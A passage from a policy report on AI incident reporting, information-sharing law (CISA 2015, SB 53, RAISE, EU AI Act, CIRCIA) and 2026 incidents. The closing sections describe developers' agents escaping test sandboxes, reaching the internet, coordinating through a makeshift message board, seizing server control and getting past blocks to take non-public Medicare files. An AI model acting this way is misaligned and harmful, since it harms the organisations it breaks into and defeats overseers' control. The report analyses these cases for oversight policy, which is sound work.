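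A biological test result does not describe an attack on a computer system or a flaw in one. The Act mentions weapons of mass destruction only as one of the dangers that officials may use an indicator to prevent, which does not make a finding about weapons an indicator.

Public guidance supports this cautious reading. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) describes the Act as protecting indicators and defensive measures that companies share for a cybersecurity purpose. The law firm Alston & Bird's *CISA Releases the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* explains that information about AI may be protected if it qualifies as an indicator or a defensive measure.

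The biological result would have some protection even without the 2015 Act. CAISI may have promised confidentiality in its agreement with the developer, and officials could classify the result if it revealed something about weapons. The Freedom of Information Act, the main federal public-records law, also exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. But officials would have to decide that an exemption applied, and a journalist or campaign group could challenge that decision in court. The 2015 Act, by contrast, requires officials to withhold cyber threat indicators.

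### A law that keeps expiring

The 2015 Act had a ten-year term and expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* describes a temporary law that revived it until 30 January 2026. The Act then lapsed again briefly, until President Trump signed an extension on 3 February that runs to 30 September 2026 and leaves the definitions unchanged. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (Brown, 2026) reports that this extension applies retroactively from the original expiry date.

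Congress kept the Act from expiring in September by extending it again in a temporary funding law. Its protections now last until 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reported that this was still the deadline on 23 November.

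A longer renewal depends on the annual defence bill. The version the House of Representatives passed would extend the Act through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. It would also add a definition of AI, update the sharing procedures and address AI used strictly for cybersecurity. Thirty-five business associations support it, but the Senate failed to open debate on its own defence bill in July. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) said after the November elections that the bill's future was uncertain. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, has also blocked a long renewal because he wants it to address his concerns about free speech.

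The associations argue that another lapse would seriously damage Gold Eagle. Several of them wrote in a July letter, quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), that the administration had made clear the programme depended on the Act. But Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reports that the 2025 lapse appears to have had only a limited effect on sharing.

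The experience of 2025 is a good reason to doubt that sharing would collapse immediately if legal protections lapsed. But that lapse was short, companies had reason to expect Congress to renew a popular law, and many had long-standing relationships with the people they shared with. A developer setting up a new channel has fewer established habits to rely on, and its lawyers may not want to build it around protections that could disappear within weeks. Retroactive renewal only helps so much, because a company has to decide what to share before it knows whether Congress will act.

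### Lawyers' warnings about Gold Eagle

Two days after Gold Eagle's launch, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reported a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by submitting vulnerabilities. The flaws themselves probably fit the Act's definitions, so the concern is whether a submission meets the Act's other conditions.

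Part of the problem is that a report may go through a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. In a July alert, the law firm K&L Gates advised companies not to assume that this counted as sharing with the federal government or satisfied the Act's required process. If the university counts as a private recipient, a company might still be safe from lawsuits, because the DHS process is required only for sharing with the federal government. Protection from public-records requests would then probably depend on how the university passed the report to officials. Both points are inferences from the Act's wording. The government could remove much of the doubt by stating which submissions qualify.

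The institute has little reason to exploit the secrets companies share with it, because it is a federally funded research centre that must be independent and generally may not compete with private companies. However, the Defense Department sponsors it, and such centres owe their sponsors full disclosure of their affairs. Companies will want to know how that duty fits with promises of confidentiality. They also need to check their own contracts before sending details of a flaw in a supplier's product.

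Independent researchers who find flaws have even less certainty. Since May 2022, the Justice Department has directed federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main computer crime law for good-faith security research. This policy does not stop private lawsuits or state prosecutions, and a later administration could change it.

#### The older protection for infrastructure

K&L Gates also suggested that companies look at the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme, which is based on a 2002 law and has no expiry date. The programme protects approved submissions from public-records requests and regulatory use. The law also bars others from using a submission directly in a civil lawsuit if the company made it in good faith, but they can use the same facts if they obtain them independently.

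The programme covers non-public information about the security of critical infrastructure, including tests of how well a system would resist an attack. A developer's finding that its model could break into a particular type of water-pump controller might qualify. A biological test score would be much less likely to qualify unless it came with an assessment of a specific threat to, say, hospitals or the water supply. AI is not one of the recognised infrastructure sectors, so a developer can't submit everything it knows about its own model.

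### Should AI developers get their own protection?

The best argument for a new law is that existing law most clearly protects the information developers have the least reason to hide. A company isn't embarrassed when its model finds a flaw in somebody else's browser. But a result showing that the model can help with a biological weapon might delay a launch worth billions of dollars, and the 2015 Act offers almost no protection for sharing it. The defence bill might not fix this, because the AI provisions MeriTalk describes concern cybersecurity.

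Congress could add capability results and jailbreaks to the information the Act protects, and approve CAISI as a recipient. It could also let developers discuss safety findings with one another without fear of violating competition law, while keeping the existing ban on price-fixing and similar agreements. These changes would make it easier for a company's safety staff to address its lawyers' concerns about sharing.

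The objection to legal immunity is that it could protect a negligent company. Suppose a developer tells CAISI in March that its model can help users work with dangerous viruses, releases it in April without better safeguards, and someone uses it to cause an outbreak in May. If the March report protected the company from lawsuits over the outbreak, despite its carelessness, the company would have less reason to spend money on safeguards, and victims would bear the losses.

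A law can avoid this by protecting the report but not the company's conduct. The US system for investigating air accidents works similarly. Victims suing for damages generally can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions as evidence, so investigators have a better chance of hearing what went wrong. Victims can still hold airlines responsible for their mistakes by proving the facts in other ways.

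A bill introduced in November 2026 would create a comparable board for cyber and AI incidents within CISA. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board could not regulate, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings. It would be reasonable for the bill to keep the board's conclusions out of court, but if it also barred lawsuits over facts the board uncovered, victims could be worse off than if the board had never investigated.

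Even a narrow protection can make enforcement harder. If only the developer knows about a dangerous result and regulators are barred from using its report, they may have no other way to prove the problem. The developer could then share its worst findings to keep them out of an enforcement case. A new law should therefore let regulators act on the same facts if they get them from another source, and leave any separate duty to report in place, as the 2015 Act does.

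It is hard to tell how much more developers would share under such a law, because the public cannot count the results that lawyers advised developers to withhold. OpenAI's work with UK AISI and Anthropic's with US nuclear specialists went ahead without such a law, though mostly on problems the companies wanted help with.

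## When does the law compel developers to report, and does that help or harm voluntary sharing?

California and the European Union require frontier developers to report certain serious incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. A US rule on reporting cyber incidents is nearly complete. Most of these duties apply only after something has gone badly wrong, so a developer that discovers a dangerous capability in testing can often keep the details from officials without breaking any of these laws.

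### Four sets of rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same threshold as in Executive Order 14110. They have to report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines as any of four events:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
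- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

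New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses nearly the same definitions as California's law. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that an amendment signed in March brought the act closer to California's law but kept a much shorter reporting deadline.

The EU's AI Act places its reporting duty on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies can show they comply by signing a code of practice, which adds deadlines and procedures. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, signatories also have to look for incidents in media reports and research papers, and give outsiders a way to report them.

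The US cyber rule comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). Congress wrote it partly because the 2015 Act doesn't require anyone to report an incident, according to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*. CISA sent its final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

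CIRCIA will probably cover the largest AI developers. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027 and to apply to most companies above small-business size in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, which include information technology. But industry and Congress have complained that the 2024 proposal was too broad, and Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* says CISA may still change who is covered.

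| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice | CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Not yet in force |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident, such as a death or major disruption of infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Substantial cyber incident or ransom payment |
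| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a ransom payment |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | CISA |
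| Confidentiality | Exempt from the state's public-records law | Exempt from the state's public-records law | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Exempt from public-records laws, with limits on use by regulators and courts |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No set fine, but CISA can issue a subpoena and ask a court to enforce it |

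In both states, a developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. All frontier developers have a duty to report, but the fines for failing to do so apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The state penalties are small for companies whose launches can be worth billions of dollars. An EU fine could be much larger, since 3% of a €20 billion turnover would be €600 million.

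The recipients also differ in what they can do with a report. California's Office of Emergency Services mainly handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, so it may need outside help to understand why a model deceived its developer. It can pass reports to the federal government but doesn't have to. New York's office will have dedicated funding, because the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes large developers pay its running costs. The Frontier Model Forum rightly notes that requiring companies to report incidents doesn't give officials the ability to respond to them.

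### A dangerous finding with no incident

In the earlier example, a developer's testers find, two weeks before a launch, that a new model gives useful help with growing a dangerous virus. Nobody outside the company has used the model, and it has harmed no one.

In California, this finding is not a critical safety incident, so neither the 15-day reporting deadline nor the 24-hour duty applies. Two other duties might bring the finding to light. One is that a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results by the day it releases a new model, though it has nothing to publish if it cancels the release. It may remove details from the summary to protect public safety or trade secrets. It must keep the full version for five years but doesn't have to send it to the state.

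Normally every three months, large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model. This would cover the danger that a model working inside the company evades oversight. The virus finding is mainly about what customers could do, so the developer could reasonably leave it out.

An employee could still tell the government. SB 53 bars a developer from retaliating against staff responsible for managing these risks who report to the state attorney general or a federal authority. The staff must have good reason to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. This is a useful backstop, but it depends on one employee accepting the risks of disclosure that the company chose to avoid.

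The result in New York would be much the same, since the shorter deadline makes no difference if the finding doesn't trigger the duty to report. But Wiley points out that the new office can write rules requiring additional reports, so it could perhaps ask for findings like this one without a new law.

The EU would probably learn the most. The finding is not a serious incident, but the code requires signatories to give the AI Office a report on each new model, including their assessment of its risks, by about the time they release it. Officials would therefore see the virus result even though the model had harmed nobody, but they might not see it before the launch. They would also have no right to a report on a model that the company kept out of Europe. Companies can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, and show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

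The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) would not compel a developer to report the result of a biology test, because it covers only events that "actually" jeopardise a computer system or the information on it. Even a finding that the model could break into hospital networks would not be reportable until someone, or the model itself, broke into one.

The state laws also may not require developers to report a serious theft. If spies copied a model's weights and nobody was injured as a result, the developer would not have to report a critical safety incident in California or New York. The EU code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. CIRCIA would probably cover the theft too, as a substantial loss of confidentiality.

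The states focus on injury, but they also cover deception. If an AI agent secretly disables its monitoring during ordinary work, the developer may have to report it before anyone is hurt. The duty doesn't apply if testers provoked the behaviour in an evaluation designed to do so. This exclusion is sensible because developers could otherwise avoid reports by running fewer tests.

### Proposals in Congress

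The main federal bill on reporting is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. The bill would also let the Commerce Department suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

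The original bill would also have stopped states from imposing new reporting duties on developers. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would expand incident reporting and that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which helps her version, but she will have to reintroduce it in January and President Trump could veto it.

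Two other proposals could cover findings like the one about the virus. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would require developers to promptly report "material" safety and security incidents, including dangerous cyber capabilities. Under such a rule, Anthropic might have had to report Claude Mythos Preview's capabilities before anyone misused them. Crowell & Moring's examples don't include biological capabilities, so it is less certain that the framework would cover the virus finding.

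Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would take part of the decision to report away from developers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that outside evaluators would regularly review each developer and report any "imminent enumerated risk" to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Biological weapons are among the risks that could justify blocking a model, so an evaluator who saw the virus result might have to report it, depending on how the final text defined "imminent".

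The draft also serves Anthropic's interests. It would override some state laws, and the government could block a model only if the Commerce Department persuaded a federal judge. That requirement would have made the sudden suspension of Claude Fable 5 much harder. Still, an outside evaluator has less reason than the developer to let an alarming result wait until after the launch.

### How a duty could discourage sharing

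Under New York's law, taking part in a sharing forum could expose a company to reporting duties, as the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) fears. The law's 72-hour reporting deadline can start running when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident involving its model has occurred. If a competitor tells a developer through the FMF that criminals used the developer's model in a deadly attack, that warning could start the 72 hours. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer that the company's engineers not attend FMF meetings.

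This problem should be rare at present, because most of what the FMF's members exchange, such as jailbreaks and test results, doesn't describe an incident under either state law. The laws' narrow reporting triggers leave dangerous findings unreported, but they also mean that most voluntary exchanges don't create a duty to report. If lawmakers made dangerous capabilities reportable, the FMF's concern would apply to many more conversations.

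Companies could also become less open if their reports can be used against them in court. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the reporting section of the RAISE Act, requires the new office to consider sending reports to the state attorney general, who can sue developers under the same law. Neither state's reporting provisions limit how the attorney general may use a report. The exemption from public-records requests keeps reports from journalists, but a victim's lawyer can still ask a court for them.

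SB 53 may also give companies a reason to make weaker promises, because it allows the state to fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. The Future of Life Institute compared companies' commitments using 2025 documents. It found that Anthropic had said it "will notify" the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the company's second-level standard. Google DeepMind said only that it would "aim to share" information about a model that posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The institute found no comparable commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

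Under SB 53, a company's lawyer would prefer Google DeepMind's wording to Anthropic's, and might prefer no promise at all. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. There is no public evidence that any company weakened a promise because of the law, but lawmakers could remove the incentive to do so by requiring the notice directly.

The FMF is less convincing when it argues that short deadlines may force companies to file unreliable reports before they have worked out what went wrong. In both states, the initial report needs only the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and the developer can amend it later.

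Having to report one event to several authorities is a more practical burden. If thieves stole a model's weights and used them to injure people, a developer might have to notify New York, California, the EU and CISA on different schedules. Both states can accept compliance with an equally strict federal standard instead, although New York would still want copies of the reports.

### The case for compulsion

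Supporters of compulsory reporting argue that voluntary channels fail when disclosure would hurt the developer. A developer that reports a finding may have its launch delayed and lose customers to a competitor that found the same thing and kept quiet. Requiring every developer to report reduces that disadvantage. It also helps safety staff, who can tell their managers that the law requires a report.

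California's lawmakers argued similarly in SB 53's findings that some developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent and insufficient, and that the government needed mandatory, standardised reports. Lau and colleagues note that in November the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also called for mandatory reporting of AI incidents.

US cybersecurity policy has already moved toward mandatory reporting. The government long relied on companies to report attacks voluntarily. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) explains that Congress decided to require reports after the attack on Colonial Pipeline and the SolarWinds attack, in which spies hid malicious code in an update to widely used software. This shows that lawmakers lost confidence in voluntary reporting, but we can't yet tell whether requiring reports works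 better, because the rule that carries out the law is still not in force more than four years after Congress passed it.

A company can't report a capability it never tested for, so a legal duty to report results works only alongside a duty to test. A company that has to report may also send only the minimum required, and a law could hardly require cooperation as close as OpenAI's with UK AISI.

### What aviation has tried

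The FMF mentions aviation as a field with lessons for AI. US aviation has combined compulsory and voluntary reporting for about fifty years. Airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents, while pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can voluntarily report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A crash in December 1974 showed why the voluntary channel was needed. A TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

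The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The space agency NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the reports the following year. Its analysts remove identifying details before they share what they learned. The FAA generally waives fines and suspensions for people who report an accidental violation within ten days, and it doesn't use the reports for enforcement. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

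The system has received more than two million reports. Compulsory accident reporting didn't stop people from using a voluntary channel, at least when the two kinds of report went to different recipients and people who reported early got some protection.

Denmark went further with a 2001 law that required aviation staff to report near misses and gave them confidentiality and protection from punishment if they did so promptly. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, received about 980 reports from its controllers in the first year, up from about 15 a year. Because the duty and the protection began together, we can't tell how much each contributed to the increase. But the increase is strong evidence that a duty to report need not make people more secretive.

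These results may not carry over fully to AI. Aviation has many thousands of pilots, so removing a name from a report can hide who made a mistake. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and officials could often guess which one had sent an anonymous report. Reporting a problem could also delay a developer's product worth billions, a risk that pilots don't usually face. Protection from fines would therefore do less to persuade a developer than a pilot.

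CIRCIA, a 2022 statute, applies some of the same ideas to companies. It generally stops regulators from acting against a company based solely on its report, and it keeps the report out of court as evidence. If a company fails to report and CISA must subpoena it, CISA can pass what it obtains to prosecutors and regulators. A company that reports on time therefore gets better treatment than one that waits for officials to find out. Nobody knows yet how well this will work, but Congress could copy this approach for AI without waiting for the cyber rule.

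A law that followed this pattern could require the developer to tell CAISI about the virus finding within a few days. CAISI could bring in biosecurity specialists but could not hand the report to an enforcement agency. Regulators and victims could still use the same facts if they got them elsewhere. A developer that hid the finding would lose the protection and could face a fine.

However, reporting to CAISI would be less reassuring than reporting to NASA, because CAISI belongs to the department that forced Fable 5 off the market. A developer would want the law to limit how CAISI could use the report, because a promise from current officials might not bind their successors.

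## What did the incidents of 2026 show about the channels?

In 2026, AI agents from at least three frontier developers got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. The cases in the table happened while the developers were training or testing models. In each case, the developer had information that the victim needed and a government might have needed too.

| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to the victim | Notice to a government | Public disclosure |
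|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | From OpenAI, unknown; Hugging Face had told law enforcement by 16 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agent on an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September, because the victim was a government agency | By 24 September, by the prime minister |
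| Anthropic's models at three organisations | From April, exact dates unknown | 23–24 July | 27 July, though one organisation was still out of reach on 30 July | Unknown | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini test | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September, when Google confirmed a press report |

These cases are a biased sample, so they can show how a channel fails but not how often. If a developer promptly tells the victim and the right agency about an intrusion, and nobody announces it, the public never learns that the channel worked. By early October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Most of those notices have no public timeline, and some may have been prompt. Google may also have told its victim and a government in May.

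### Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the platform while looking for material that would help them pass a hacking test. Hugging Face caught the intrusion and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

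OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its research systems. Its staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server. The companies realised they were probably investigating the same intrusion. OpenAI told Hugging Face this the same day and told the public the day after.

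Almost all of the delay came from late detection. OpenAI discovered its part in the break-in nine days after it began, and disclosure then took about a day. Direct contact between the two security teams solved the case, though an ISAC alert might have solved it sooner, because OpenAI could have recognised its own server in the alert.

OpenAI also had earlier chances to notice:

- On or around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet against the rules and use an improvised message board that agents had set up to exchange notes.
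- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were probing the research network during a hacking evaluation. The on-call team advised that the evaluation could continue.
- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software server. They shut it down, rebuilt it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

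These were precursor events, and OpenAI now accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. It says the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its categories of safety or security incident, so recognising the problem took expertise from several teams. The leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time that the message board was significant. A better channel to CAISI would have made little difference in June if the people who would have used it did not know they had anything to report.

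One established channel worked quickly. On 6 July, a day after discovering the compromise, OpenAI reported the flaw in the server's software to its maker, JFrog, which could then repair its product. But in July no US agency had a published procedure for receiving the more worrying news, that agents had broken out of a test and were cooperating. The voluntary practices on agent incidents came out three months later. Early access under Executive Order 14409 wouldn't have helped either, because the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not reach such a model.

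It is also unknown whether OpenAI used the Frontier Model Forum's exchange to warn other developers before 21 July. The agreement would probably have covered a warning about agents acting on their own. The other members had reason to want one, since they ran similar tests.

### How much outsiders could find out

OpenAI quickly admitted that its models were responsible, but took longer to explain how the incident had happened. Within days, executives at other AI companies publicly demanded more detail, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, and published it on 26 August, 36 days after its first announcement. That report made the warning signs of May and June public, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

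On the same day, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research published their own analysis. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they listed. This was more access than outsiders usually get, and it let them describe how the agents had cooperated.

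However, OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded the earlier warning signs, so the public depends on OpenAI's own account of why nobody acted on them.

A six-day review must be narrow, and METR thinks that limited first investigations can get basic facts out faster. It wants investigators conducting a full inquiry into causes to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Officials would need much the same access. The public descriptions of CAISI's agreements cover model testing, which would show what the agents can do but not why an on-call team let them continue.

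### Anthropic searched its own records

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. The review began two days later and covered 141,006 evaluation runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff halted all cyber evaluations on the first day of the review and had found three incidents by the second. In the most serious, a model accessed several hundred rows of real data in a company's database.

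Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment, which belonged to an outside company called Irregular, was connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and acknowledges that checking the connections beforehand or watching the logs in real time could have revealed the problem sooner.

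The earliest intrusions dated from April, so some went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic notified the victims the following Monday, three days after it had identified all three cases. Most of the delay again came from failing to detect the intrusions, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything either.

By 30 July Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. A government coordinator could help, as CISA does when a software maker doesn't answer a researcher. Anthropic's post does not mention notifying a government, so it is unclear whether the company asked for such help.

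Anthropic emphasised that its models had used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's had exploited an unknown flaw to escape. Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a model's tendency to act as its developer intends. The distinction matters more for preventing the next incident than for notification, because a company whose database has been accessed needs to know either way.

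The sequence is good evidence that developers should share warnings with each other early. OpenAI's public statement led Anthropic to find three intrusions within three days. If OpenAI had described its May warning signs to the other Frontier Model Forum members in June, Anthropic might have checked its test environments a month earlier. But it might also have ignored the warning, because an agent reaching the internet during a test sounds much less urgent than an attack on a well-known company.

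### Eighty-four days in Australia

The Medicare case is the clearest example of late disclosure. An internal OpenAI model was researching spending on medicines when it ran into blocks on a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance scheme. The model got around the blocks and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records.

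The intrusion took place on 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, during a review of past training and testing. The company wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. OpenAI therefore learned of the incident within 55 days, then took at least 29 more to write to the agency.

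The 29 days are harder to excuse because from August OpenAI chose to wait, whereas before then it could not report something it hadn't found. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He said it had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age.

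His later view is right for this case. Services Australia confirmed in mid-September that the flaw was real, so the portal had remained open to anyone else who found the same route. OpenAI could have emailed the agency in August, before finishing its investigation, to say only that a model had got in and roughly how. The agency could then have started repairs a month earlier.

#### An email to the tip line

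OpenAI sent its notice to an inbox where members of the public report security problems. *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. The five-paragraph message described what the model had done, but it opened by giving notice of "a security vulnerability" and recommended that the agency look into it. OpenAI followed the normal procedure for disclosing a software flaw, although its own agent had already exploited this one.

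The message then moved slowly through the government:

- Services Australia's security team read it on 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September and reported it that day to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency.
- The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email.
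- Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian.

So the choice of recipient added roughly another nine days to the delay. Australia had no reporting regime for AI incidents that specified whom a foreign developer should contact. But OpenAI did have contacts in the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, and the breach did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report that also relays the Guardian. It is not clear whether Altman knew about the breach then. If he did not, OpenAI had the same trouble passing information upwards as it had before the Hugging Face attack.

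A single federal inbox could not have served all the victims. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reports that OpenAI's agents had also gained access to non-public information in systems run by New South Wales and Victoria, including a health reporting system. A national contact point could have told each state and noticed that the cases were related.

#### The government's complaints

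Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach while in New York for the UN General Assembly. He said he was extremely concerned and that OpenAI had taken too long to disclose it (ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026)). Jo Briskey, the Labor MP who chairs the parliamentary committee on AI, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

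Kwon agreed at the hearing that Services Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's email. The company deserves some credit for reporting it, but the incident also shows how dependent a government can be on a developer's honesty, even when its own system is attacked.

The government also handled the matter imperfectly. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, admitted that the agency could manage the inbox better. The tabled messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

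On 16 September, after the email but before Albanese's announcement, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, along with six reports, none of which covered the Australian case. According to Tom's Hardware, cases affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track", under which OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Delaying public details is sensible while a flaw is still open, but an open flaw is also a reason to tell the system's owner at once, since the owner has to close it.

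### What each promised to change

OpenAI's August technical report dealt mostly with detection. The company said it would set severity levels at which staff must escalate signs of misaligned behaviour, name the teams that must respond, and specify who decides whether to stop a test or notify those affected. These changes address the failures of May and June fairly directly. The Medicare email went out two weeks after the report, so the changes had evidently not yet fixed disclosure.

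At the October hearing Kwon went further, saying OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately, give them regular updates and review its agents' testing back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. It will probably uncover more old incidents, and outsiders could then see whether OpenAI now notifies affected parties faster.

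Anthropic promised to monitor its test transcripts more continuously, improve its tools for investigating them and check its outside vendors more rigorously. It also began talks with METR about an independent review with access to all the transcripts. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, also records a temporary halt in training. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian committee that the company had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. He said the company would tell the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it did find a case.

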